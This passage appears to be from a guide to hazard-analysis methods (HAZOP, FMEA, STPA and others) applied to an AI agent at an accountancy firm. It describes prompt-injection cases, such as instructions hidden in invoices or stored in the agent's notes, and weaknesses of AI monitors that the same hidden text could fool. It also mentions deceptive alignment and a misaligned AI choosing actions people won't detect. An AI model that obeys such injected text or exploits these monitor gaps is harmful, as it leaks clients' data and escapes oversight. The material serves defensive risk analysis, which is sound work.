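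The red team could have six members. Two outside security testers would hide instructions in e-mails, attachments and software packages, and an engineer would run automated attacks of the same kind. An accountant from outside the pilot would write realistic tasks. Someone fluent in the foreign language most common among the firm's clients would repeat the attacks in that language, and a member of a client's staff would judge the agent's messages.

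OpenAI's workplace tests of Astra show why the team needs an accountant. The tests were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Under a policy on when to ask for approval, the model's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.0%, but its data exfiltration rate (sending data where it should not go) was 4.5%. An accountant can devise equally difficult cases, such as two clients with nearly the same name or a spreadsheet with another client's figures on a hidden tab.

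The security testers should make their first attacks before they read the hazard log or talk to the developers, so that they don't simply adopt the session's ideas. This work involves little disturbing material, but a tester who asks the agent to write threats to colleagues will see some. Each tester should be able to refuse a task without giving a reason.

If the firm and the developer can spare only four people, they should keep the facilitator, the system engineer, the accountant and the outsider. The facilitator would also act as scribe, so the team would need to stop after each hazard while the facilitator writes the entry and reads it back.

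## Running a guide-word or what-if session

The facilitator opens the office agent session by reading the scope sheet to the team and asking whether anything on it has changed. The safety specialist then summarises the model's test results, which the team needs to judge how the model might fail. For the same reason, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) tested Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, before listing its hazards in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They found, for example, that it struggled to keep track of four or more related variables.

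The facilitator also shows one finished worksheet row so that everyone knows how much detail to give. The scribe projects the worksheet so people can correct it as they go.

### HAZOP: working through the guide words

In a HAZOP, the team first divides the system into functions, each small enough to describe in a sentence. The office agent has eight: read e-mail, send e-mail, get approval, edit files, run code, keep notes, check actions (the monitor's job) and suspend the agent.

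The team then writes down the intent of each function. For sending e-mail, this could be "The agent sends a message that its task requires, once, to the person the employee meant, after approval if that person is outside the firm." The agent can get any part of this wrong, including the message, the number of copies, the recipient and the timing. If the engineer and the accountant can't agree on the sentence, the scribe records the disagreement, because employees will probably misunderstand the function too.

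Next, the facilitator combines each function with each guide word. Most of the standard words work for an agent once the team agrees on what they mean, but the list below adds "unasked".

| Guide word | Meaning for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| No | The agent does not act, or a safeguard does not respond |
| More, less | Too many messages, too much access, too little of a document read |
| As well as | The agent does the task and something else |
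| Part of | The agent completes only some of the task |
| Reverse | The agent does the opposite, such as granting access instead of removing it |
| Other than | The agent acts on the wrong person, file or program |
| Early, late | An action, approval or shutdown comes at the wrong time |
| Unasked | The agent acts although nobody with authority gave it the task |

The guide word "as well as" covers an extra action during a task an employee started, while "unasked" covers an action no employee started, such as obeying an instruction in an incoming e-mail.

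Ten guide words and eight functions make 80 combinations, which take four hours to review at three minutes each. A few make no sense, and the team can quickly skip them. A chemical plant takes far longer. In 1963, three people at Imperial Chemical Industries met three days a week for four months to study one phenol plant. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which adapts the method to robots, warns that too few guide words can weaken a study as much as too many.

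Suppose the facilitator reads out "send e-mail, unasked". The outsider, a security specialist, suggests that someone could hide an instruction in an invoice. The engineer confirms that the agent reads attachments, and the accountant adds that messages inside the firm need no approval. The team first assumes that every safeguard has failed and concludes that a client's tax file would reach an employee who has no right to see it. It lists the safeguards afterwards, because people who start with them may decide too quickly that nothing can happen. The team then agrees on an action and an owner, and the facilitator moves on when the stopping rule allows.

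This entry is row 3 of the worksheet. The codes L1 to L4 refer to the losses on the scope sheet: leaked information, lost or corrupted records, lost money, and harm outside the firm.

| No. | Function and guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send e-mail, other than | A reminder goes to a client with a similar name | The agent picks the wrong address | An outsider learns what a client owes (L1) | Employee's approval | Show the client number beside the address (engineer) |
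| 2 | Send e-mail, as well as | The right message includes another client's figures | The agent attaches a whole workbook | The recipient sees the figures (L1) | Employee's approval, but hidden tabs are easy to miss | Attach only the pages needed, as a PDF (engineer) |
| 3 | Send e-mail, unasked | The agent forwards a tax file to a colleague | An outsider hid an instruction in an invoice | An employee sees confidential data (L1) | Monitor | Require approval for internal messages with client files (engineer) |
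| 4 | Get approval, late | An employee approves a reminder three days after the agent wrote it | A long weekend | A client who has already paid pays again (L3) | None | Cancel drafts that nobody approves within four hours (engineer) |
| 5 | Get approval, more | The agent asks for approval 60 times in an afternoon | Many small tasks | The employee stops reading the messages (L1, L3) | None | Record the number of requests and the time spent on each (accountant) |
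| 6 | Edit files, part of | The agent updates half a ledger and stops | The connection fails | The totals are wrong (L2) | Nightly backup | Edit a copy and replace the original at the end (engineer) |
| 7 | Edit files, more | The agent deletes year-end files along with duplicates | The files have the same names | The firm notices months later (L2) | Backups, but only for 30 days | Keep deleted files for a year (IT administrator) |
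| 8 | Run code, other than | A program loads a malicious package | The agent gets a package name wrong, and an attacker has registered the wrong name | The package alters files on the shared drive (L2) | Sandbox and monitor | Allow only packages on an approved list (IT administrator) |
| 9 | Run code, as well as | A program leaves payroll data in an open folder | The agent does not delete a temporary file | Colleagues can read salaries (L1) | Monitor | Delete temporary files automatically (engineer) |
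| 10 | Keep notes, as well as | The agent saves an outsider's instruction in its notes | It copies text from an e-mail | The agent follows the instruction in later tasks (L1, L3) | Monitor, if it checks the notes | Find out whether it does (monitor's engineer) |
| 11 | Check actions, no | The monitor does not respond | Its server is down | The agent may act unchecked (L1 to L4) | Unknown | Switch the monitor off in a test (safety specialist) |
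| 12 | Suspend agent, late | The agent goes on damaging files until morning | Nobody is on duty at night | The firm loses a day's records (L2) | Nightly backup | Put someone on call or stop edits overnight (IT administrator) |

Some rows describe the failure of a safeguard that other rows rely on. For example, rows 1 and 2 rely on the employee's approval, and row 5 describes how the employee could start approving out of habit. The scribe should link these rows so that anyone who relies on the safeguard sees its weakness.

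Two safeguards also protect less than they seem to if one cause can defeat both. The agent and its monitor are both AI models, so the same hidden text might deceive them. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), Colin Chambers, a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes a similar weakness in a self-driving factory vehicle, whose fault detector could fail together with its main AI if both had learned from similar data.

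### From worksheet to hazard log

After the session, the scribe copies every row into the hazard log and adds its date, the version of the scope sheet, a deadline, its status and, eventually, the reason for closing it. The scribe also lists the combinations for which the team found nothing, so that later readers can tell them from combinations the team skipped.

Khlaaf and colleagues' worksheet has two further columns worth copying. In one, the team re-rates the hazard as if the new control were in place. In the other, it records how someone will verify the control. The second column discourages actions that are too vague to verify, such as "improve the monitor". A verifiable action would be to make the monitor block at least 95 of 100 specified attacks.

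### SWIFT: asking what if

SWIFT is faster than HAZOP because the team considers a whole stage of work at a time. Ziosi and colleagues describe SWIFT as guided brainstorming that combines prompts such as timing and amount with "what if" questions. For the office agent, the accountant could begin by describing how the firm sends its monthly payment reminders. The facilitator would then name one category of prompt at a time and ask the team for "what if" questions.

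| Category | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | What if two employees start the reminders on the same day? | Clients get two reminders, because neither agent knows about the other's task. |
| Amount | What if a client has 400 unpaid invoices? | The agent may read only the first part of the list. The engineer will find the limit. |
| People | What if the employee who started the task goes on leave? | Nobody reads the clients' replies. |
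| Outside services | What if the e-mail provider is down for a day? | The agent may send a day's messages at once, some of them out of date. |
| Misuse | What if an employee asks what colleagues earn? | The agent searches every file the employee can open, including files shared by mistake. |
| Change | What if the developer replaces the model overnight? | The scope sheet no longer describes the system. |

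In the first example, both agents do what their users asked. A team that examines one function at a time could easily overlook the double reminder, but an accountant who has seen two colleagues chase the same client would probably think of it. SWIFT relies more on such experience because its questions are broader, and an inexperienced team may ask only obvious questions.

The scribe records causes, consequences, safeguards and actions, as in a HAZOP. The team should compare its entries with a checklist only after it runs out of questions, since people who see a list first tend to stay within it. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduces a suitable list, which Microsoft calls a first iteration. It covers failures specific to agents and failures that agents share with older AI systems. For each item without a matching entry, the team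 either adds a hazard or writes down why the item doesn't apply.

### FMEA: examining each part

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts by listing the system's parts. The office agent's parts include the model, the monitor, the approval window, the connection to the mail server, the sandbox and the memory file. For each part, the team asks how it could fail, what would cause that, and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. The approval window, for example, could fail to open, show an old draft, leave out an attachment or record a click that nobody made.

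Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. Chambers scored four failures of the factory vehicle in this way:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
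|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Its training data are contaminated | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| It cannot settle on a route | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Someone attacks its sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The attack on the sensors has the highest severity but the lowest priority number, below a failure whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. That order might be right if attacks are rare enough, but multiplying the scores can't show whether it is, because the scores are ordinal. They rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A failure with severity 10 may be a thousand times worse than one with severity 7.

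Priority numbers can rank a less costly failure above a more costly one. Suppose the accountancy firm scores two failures of the office agent. Sending a client's records to a criminal gets 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 160. Sending a duplicate reminder gets 4, 8 and 6, which multiply to 192, so the firm would deal with duplicate reminders first. But if the leak would cost £2 million and happen once in a hundred years, its average yearly cost is £20,000. If each duplicate reminder costs £100 and the firm sends 50 a year, the reminders cost £5,000 a year. The leak would then cost four times as much on average, and it is also harder to detect.

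Multiplying the scores also gives very different failures the same number. A severe, rare and easily detected failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does a trivial one with scores of 2, 5 and 6. In 2019 the American and German car industries dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook and replaced it with a table that gives most weight to severity.

Khlaaf and colleagues also used a table, giving each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), then looking up the decision for that pair. A catastrophic hazard is unacceptable if it is frequent, probable or occasional. Even if it is improbable, managers have to review it before they accept it. The categories still depend on judgement, but a low probability or easy detection can't offset a catastrophic severity.

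### How group discussion loses ideas

In all three techniques, a team can lose ideas during discussion. Only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget their ideas or decide it is too late to raise them. The first speaker also influences what the others suggest. If the engineer begins with hidden instructions in e-mail, the next few suggestions will probably be about e-mail too. Junior staff may keep quiet when a manager has already called a safeguard reliable.

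Psychologists have measured how many ideas are lost when people work in a group by comparing groups with the same number of people working alone. In *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?*, Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) gave problems to twelve groups of four and to 48 people working alone. One problem was to imagine what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb on each hand. The researchers then combined the individuals' answers into twelve sets, each from four people, and removed duplicates. These sets averaged about 68 ideas, compared with about 37 for the groups that worked together.

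Most later experiments had the same result. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 comparisons between groups and people working alone. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four found no difference. Diehl and Stroebe then tested possible explanations and found that waiting to speak mattered most. They put participants in separate rooms. Some could talk whenever they liked, and others had to wait until a light showed that nobody else was speaking. Those who had to wait produced far fewer ideas, even when they couldn't hear anyone else.

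Most participants in this research were students with no special knowledge of the problem, and the main measure was the number of ideas. Hazard identification depends more on combining what different people know. In row 3, the security specialist knew about hidden instructions and the accountant knew that internal messages need no approval, and neither fact alone was enough to identify the hazard. The experiments support putting individual work before the discussion, but they don't show that a team should skip the discussion.

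The simplest remedy is silent writing. At the start of each function, everyone writes down possible deviations for two minutes. This adds 16 minutes to the session for the office agent, but all seven people can work at once instead of waiting to speak. Each person then reads out one idea in turn until none are left, with the most senior person going last. The team discusses the ideas only after the scribe has recorded them all. This is close to the nominal group technique, a standard meeting procedure that usually ends with a private vote.

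Collecting ideas anonymously helps when people are afraid to contradict a manager. Participants can send ideas to the facilitator before the session, and the facilitator reads them out in random order. In a small team, the subject of an idea may still reveal who sent it, for example when only one person knows how the backups work. The facilitator can reduce this risk by also inviting ideas from colleagues outside the team and by rewording all the ideas before reading them out.

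The Delphi technique is a slower version that also works at a distance. As Koessler and Schuett explain, experts answer questions separately and give their reasons. An organiser shares the answers without names, and the experts revise their own, usually over two to four rounds. For quantities with a known answer and for short-term forecasts, Delphi is usually more accurate than unstructured discussion. That evidence is about estimates, so it is little help in judging whether Delphi finds more hazards. Delphi can also take weeks, so it suits a few disputed entries better than a whole worksheet.

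### Published uses on AI systems

OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex is one of the earliest detailed examples for a language model. Khlaaf and colleagues did not use guide words. They based the analysis on System Hazard Analysis, which sorts hazards by their source in the system. The sources of hazards they listed included applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law, security and economic effects. They recommended a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law.

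Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample hazards. They first put two of them, biased code and code that repeats a user's bugs, in the class that requires a company to stop operations and fix the problem immediately. With controls such as usage policies and security tools, they moved both to the class in which senior managers decide whether to accept the risk. The third hazard was that Codex could help people build weapons or other safety-critical systems. They rated it catastrophic but improbable, because the model could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, and warned that the risk could grow as models improved. After controls, including rate limits, they lowered the severity from catastrophic to major and left the probability unchanged. This is hard to follow, since rate limits would reduce the chance that someone finishes a weapon without reducing the harm it could do.

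*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed adaptation of HAZOP. It examines an underwater robot that uses image recognition to find a dock. The analysis covers three levels: the whole robot, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal layers. At the first level, applying the guide word "no" to the camera data showed that the robot could drift off course, and that an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. At the second, applying "wrong" to the data labels raised the possibility that people would mislabel images. The paper also introduces the guide word "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

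The third level produced entries such as unsuitable settings for a layer. This level would be of little use for a large language model, whose layers don't have separate functions that a team could describe. Qi and colleagues expect hazards to be easier to fix at the higher levels and allow a team to stop there if it has dealt with every hazard. They admit that the choice of guide words is subjective. Their single example shows that the method can produce a worksheet, but they didn't test whether it finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP.

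Chambers used "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) as guide words for the factory vehicle. These words are easy for AI specialists to apply, but each names a fault the specialists already know about, so they work more like a checklist than the guide word "other than" does. Chambers concluded that most AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms, which is less surprising given that the study left out hardware faults.

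FMEA has recently spread to AI agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version that covers failures in data, models, tools, human organisation and governance. It adds failures in planning and action for agents, and failures in communication for groups of agents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example row for the training that aligns a model with human wishes. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which the model only appears to share those wishes, and the cause is that training rewards answers that trick human reviewers. The severity is catastrophic and the chance of detection extremely low. A team would have to know about deceptive alignment already to write that row, so FMEA only organises a known concern in this example.

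No HAZOP of a language-model agent appears to have been published as of October 2026. The worksheet for the office agent therefore applies an established method to a new kind of system, and nobody has measured how well the adapted guide words work.

Researchers have also tried using language models to fill in HAZOP worksheets for industrial processes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, and most of the safeguards they suggested were procedures for people to follow. Newer models may do better. A team that wants to try using a model should write down its own ideas first, then have an engineer check each of the model's suggestions before the scribe adds it to the log.

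## Deriving hazards from a model of the system

In a guide-word or what-if session, the team finds only the hazards that occur to someone in the room. Two other methods reduce this dependence by taking their questions from a description of the system, although people still have to answer them. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team maps who or what controls each process and asks the same four questions about every control action. In aspect-oriented hazard analysis, the team goes through a standard list of an AI system's characteristics and asks what harm each could enable.

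### STPA: losses, hazards and controls

MIT professor Nancy Leveson laid the basis for STPA in the early 2000s. She argued that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control, and that a chain of broken parts often explains them poorly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly.

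The team starts with the losses. The office agent's scope sheet lists four: leaked information (L1), lost or corrupted records (L2), lost money (L3) and harm outside the firm (L4). From these the team derives hazards in the STPA sense, meaning dangerous states of the system:

- H1: Confidential data are open to someone with no right to see them (L1).
- H2: The firm's records are wrong or incomplete (L2, L3).
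- H3: The agent follows instructions from someone with no authority over it (L1 to L4).
- H4: Work that the firm relies on has stopped without anyone noticing (L3).

A hazard in this sense can exist long before it does any damage. Records may be wrong for weeks before a client receives a wrong bill, and someone can correct them in that time. Mylius explains that the team can turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. H3 becomes "the agent must not follow instructions from anyone without authority over it".

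The team then draws the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that issues commands to something else and learns about the results through feedback. Analysts usually draw a diagram with the highest authority at the top, but a table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Replaces the model, changes the standing instructions | Test results, fault reports from the firm |
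| IT administrator | Suspends the agent, resumes it, sets its permissions | The action log, calls from colleagues |
| Employee | Gives a task, approves a message | Drafts, the agent's report on its work |
| Monitor | Blocks an action | The action that the agent proposes |
| Agent | Sends e-mail, edits files, deletes files, runs code, writes notes | Incoming e-mail, file contents, error messages |

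The agent learns from incoming e-mail whether a client has paid. But if the agent obeys an instruction in an e-mail, the sender becomes a controller who isn't in the model of the system.

Drawing the map can expose a fault before the team asks any questions. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus shows a four-box map of a Google system. The engineers saw immediately that one controller was not getting the information it needed to make decisions. The office agent has a similar gap, because the administrator can suspend the agent but learns of trouble only by reading the log or when a colleague calls.

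### One control action, four questions

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that a control action is unsafe only in a particular context. The team therefore asks when each action would be unsafe if it were absent, if someone gave it, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasted too long or not long enough. Suspending the agent seems like the safest thing anyone could do to it, yet it can be unsafe in all four ways:

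| Question | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The administrator does not suspend the agent while it is following an outsider's instructions. | H1, H3 |
| Given | The administrator suspends the agent when it has updated half a ledger. | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The administrator restores damaged files before suspending the agent, which damages them again. | H2 |
| Wrong duration | The administrator resumes the agent while an outsider's instruction is still in its notes. | H3 |
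| Wrong duration | The agent stays suspended over the end of the month, and nobody sends the reminders. | H4 |

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) recommends that each entry name the controller, the action, what is wrong with the action, the context and the hazard. "Suspension fails" would be too vague because it leaves out when the failure matters. The HAZOP worksheet for the office agent had only one row on suspension, about nobody being on duty at night. A HAZOP team could have found some of the other entries with the guide word "early", but the question about duration leads more directly to the danger of resuming too soon.

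Finally, the team looks for causes. Google's engineers, in an account published by USENIX, divide them into four kinds. The team can apply these to the case in which an outsider's instructions keep working because no suspension takes effect:

| Where the fault lies | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision | The administrator assumes that the monitor has already dealt with the problem. |
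| The feedback | The log records the agent's actions, but the administrator gets no alert. |
| The path of the command | The administrator's control panel is offline. |
| The controlled process | The agent accepts no new tasks, but a program it started earlier keeps running. |

An administrator who reacts at once could still fail because of the last cause. That cause leads to a requirement that engineers can test. Suspending the agent must stop every program it has started, and the control panel must confirm that they have stopped.

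The map contains 13 control actions, which give the team 52 questions to answer. If each question produced one unsafe control action, the team would have 208 combinations of unsafe action and type of cause to examine. Mylius suggests limiting the work by choosing the worst loss and pursuing only the unsafe actions that could lead to it.

### Google's experience

Google uses STPA to prevent outages in its own software. According to Mylius, Google's pilot study took two engineers five months of part-time work. Google claimed that finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is Google's own judgement, made in hindsight, and the cause of an incident is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict.

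The USENIX account describes a 2021 outage that shows what STPA looks for. A program at Google automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before applying the cut to give people time to object, but it never notified anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage.

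The program worked as designed with the usage figure it had. Engineers had paid much attention to how it calculated quotas but less to where the usage figures came from. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks, and one message to the right person could have prevented the outage. Google's engineers report that they often understand feedback less well than commands.

Google says that it has since found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took some weeks of an engineer's time. It does not report how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of slides, describes a smaller analysis, of a programme for training staff in generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about 50 hours on it in total, and the slides describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive".

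The method is hard to learn. Mylius expects that someone who already works in system safety could become familiar with it in a few weeks. But Holthaus found that two days was not enough to teach Google's engineers how much detail to put on a map. A typical map of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, although the software may have millions of lines of code. About half the people who registered for Google's first three-day workshop turned up, and most of those who have attended did not then analyse their own systems. The accountancy firm would probably do better to hire an experienced analyst than to send an employee on a course.

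### STPA applied to AI

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: an alert for blood infections in premature babies, a program that controls an insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps worked for all three, but the researchers had to adapt them. They considered the loss of things such as privacy and creativity, which a traditional safety analysis might leave out. They also found that a component's role can change. The infection alert advises doctors, but it in effect controls them if a hospital requires them to act on it. The office agent would control staff in the same way if the firm told them to chase every client on the agent's list.

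The alert also shows why testing a model alone can miss a hazard. The model's accuracy may be acceptable, yet a doctor who trusts it too much can still make a wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues identified another kind of cause, in which safeguards no longer match what an AI system can do. This can happen when developers retrain the system or users find new uses for it. Traditional STPA does not usually consider this cause because it assumes the system's capabilities are fixed.

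One researcher analyzed all three systems, none of which was an agent, and checked the results with experts and against the literature. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the findings depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. To prepare for the insulin pump analysis, the researcher met specialists every month for eight months.

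Mylius also cites Ayvali (2025), who applied STPA to the wider process of developing AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that STPA's steps need reinterpretation when the controller is a trained neural network, whose decision rules no engineer wrote.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published case to the office agent, an agent that resolves calendar clashes and e-mails the people affected. They list these people, ask what each of them values, and define a loss for each value. For instance, even without an attacker, a user who values privacy could lose it if they schedule treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why.

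Doshi and colleagues turn such hazards into rules that software outside the agent would enforce, such as a ban on sending people data they are not meant to see. They tested the rules on a formal model of the system, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but found none once they were added, and harmless tasks could still go ahead.

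The result applies to the formal model, since Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software. It also depends on correct labels, because software that treats a medical appointment as public would let its details through. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent, arguing that precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. The office agent falls between the two, because employees can invent new tasks for it every day.

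### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

A team that uses STPA thinks mainly about commands and feedback, so it may not ask what information the model contains or could infer. Aspect-oriented hazard analysis starts with those questions. It uses the taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues, which has four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. The taxonomy's most detailed level contains sample hazards, and assessors must add others that suit their system. They can examine each aspect in three ways.

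**Bottleneck analysis.** The team takes one aspect and imagines it at the highest level that is plausible for the system, while everything else stays the same. It then looks for thresholds at which new kinds of harm become possible. For the office agent, the aspect could be the ability to draw conclusions from scattered documents. The agent's knowledge, tools and permissions stay as they are on the scope sheet:

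| Level of the ability | What the agent can do | New harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Find a file that contains the answer | None beyond ordinary searching |
| Middle | Subtract known salaries from a department's total | An employee learns what a colleague earns |
| Highest plausible | Combine invoices, calendar entries and travel bookings | An employee learns that a client is secretly preparing to sell its business |

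At the highest level, an employee could learn about the sale just by asking the agent why the client's legal bills have risen. The employee has permission to open every file involved, so access controls don't prevent the leak, and the monitor may detect only permitted actions. The agent crosses the threshold when it can reveal something that no single file contains. Beyond that point, the firm should limit each task to the files it needs.

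**Competence and incompetence.** The team then asks what harm the agent could do by succeeding and by failing. It might succeed in working out that the sale is planned, or it might wrongly conclude that the client is bankrupt, which could lead the firm to stop work for a good customer. It might also succeed and fail at once, by detecting the sale but not realising that it is secret, and then mentioning it in a reminder to one of the client's junior staff.

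Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards from a system's competence to cause more harm than hazards from its errors. Hazards from competence are also harder to test for, because an evaluator can measure errors against a specification but cannot list every harmful thing a system might do well.

Some harms arise only when two aspects of the system combine. If the agent could only detect the sale, it would inform one employee. Because it can also send messages inside the firm without approval, it could spread the secret to all 200 employees in an afternoon.

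The number of combinations grows quickly when a team considers three aspects at a time. Ten groups of aspects make 120 sets of three, and sixty separate aspects make 34,220. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore advise assessors to look for larger combinations among known or imagined threats instead of checking every one. For example, a system with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access could plan attacks that would be impossible if any of the three were missing. Assessors then rate the severity and likelihood of the harms they find.

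### Risk taxonomies as checklists

Assessors can also take ideas from existing lists. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend catalogues from fields such as finance and biosecurity, and general collections such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in 2024. A list is most useful when the team adapts its entries to the system. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of computer intruders' techniques, includes phishing, which means tricking people with false messages. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this entry to AI systems that write a personalised message for each victim. For the office agent, a team might ask what would happen if an intruder took over an employee's account. The agent could study the employee's mailbox and write to colleagues in the employee's style, without anyone having to approve the messages.

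The main objection to checklists is that they suggest completeness. A team that has written something beside each of sixty aspects may feel finished, and a manager who sees the full table may agree. But lists of known risks contain only what other people have already noticed. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they describe their own method as sampling. Readers can easily miss that warning when a summary gives only the number of items covered.

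Rismani and colleagues argue that the list of losses at the start of an STPA can't force an analyst to be thorough, but it lets other people see what the analyst left out and object. This is a good reason to write lists down, provided that someone outside the team reads them and has the authority to add entries. The log should also show which hazards came from the list, because the list has large gaps if many came from elsewhere.

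### Breadth or depth

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth, but Mylius argues that a developer that already knows of a few potentially catastrophic hazards should concentrate on preventing them instead of aiming for full coverage. The choice depends partly on how much the developer trusts its existing list. A missing category may be the greater danger if the list came from one informal workshop, but a weakness in a safeguard may matter more if several independent teams have produced similar lists.

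Depth can also reveal hazards that a survey would miss. A team surveying Google's systems could have written "incorrect quota" in a few minutes, but it would have needed to study the feedback to discover that a cut could wait unnoticed for weeks. But a team could also analyse the office agent's suspension controls for a month without noticing that the agent can infer a secret sale.

For the office agent, the developer could spend a day on the aspects and then use STPA for suspension, approval and monitoring, since many other safeguards depend on them. A developer of a general-purpose model should spend a larger share of its time looking broadly for hazards, because it knows less about how people will use the model.

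### Using language models to list hazards

Much of this work is repetitive, so analysts may want to give it to a language model. Mylius argues that STPA suits this use because it divides the analysis into small, defined tasks and records how each answer follows from the last, so people can check the reasoning. He says other systematic methods have the same advantage. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend using language models to generate ideas, with people selecting from the results.

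There is little evidence that models do this well. In the HAZOP experiment on industrial processes, most of the models' scenarios were invalid. Mylius cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who examined the use of language models for safety arguments and concluded that people should treat this use as experimental until research shows it is valid. Mylius thinks newer reasoning models could soon be much more reliable, but he did not test this.

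*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool that uses a language model, and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The analysis identified several hazards. Someone could steer the results by tampering with the system description, the tool could fail to record a call to the model, or it could e-mail a report that still contained errors. The researchers derived 29 principles for the tool from this analysis. The principles make the process easier to audit, but they don't show how many of the hazards the tool lists are real or how many it misses.

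A language model's answers will also have the same gaps as the map. If the team forgets that the office agent keeps notes, the model may answer every question about the other control actions without mentioning that an instruction could be hidden in the notes. People should therefore draw the map themselves. Once they have listed their own hazards, the model can suggest answers to the 52 questions, and the engineer and the accountant can mark each suggestion as real, wrong or already in the log. Checking 208 suggested causes at two minutes each would take them about seven hours, so they should start with the causes that could lead to the worst losses.

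## Writing scenarios and estimating their likelihood

Some entries in a hazard log describe harm that has never happened, so a team cannot estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. For such harms, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using two separate groups. One writes detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe could happen. The other, modelled on insurance underwriters, estimates how often each scenario would occur and how much damage it would do.

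Carpenter and colleagues contrast frontier AI with new medicines. A regulator may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like. With frontier AI, analysts may be unable to describe the harm. They may also believe that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

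In this approach, every possible catastrophe is one that people have observed, one that they have only imagined, or one that nobody has thought of yet. Given unlimited time, history would reveal them all. Writing scenarios lets people consider some of them before they happen. Each round has five steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one scenario.
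2. The underwriters estimate its probability over a set period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. The agency publishes the scenario and the new estimates, then begins another round.

The combined figure leaves out scenarios that nobody has imagined, so it is not an estimate of the total risk. Publishing scenarios is also risky because criminals could copy them. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system could learn which actions people are ready to detect and choose others. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although organisations would then learn less from each other.

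### The precedent in terrorism insurance

American insurers already estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. The U.S. Treasury collects data from them for its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, and each year's request contains a new scenario, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The first collection, in 2016, was voluntary, but later ones have been mandatory.

In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. (The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) notes that the 2024 request collected data for 2023, which is probably why the date was already past.) The text gives the size of the bomb, the wind direction and the area the caesium reaches. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers there and add up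 the property damage, lost business and medical costs.

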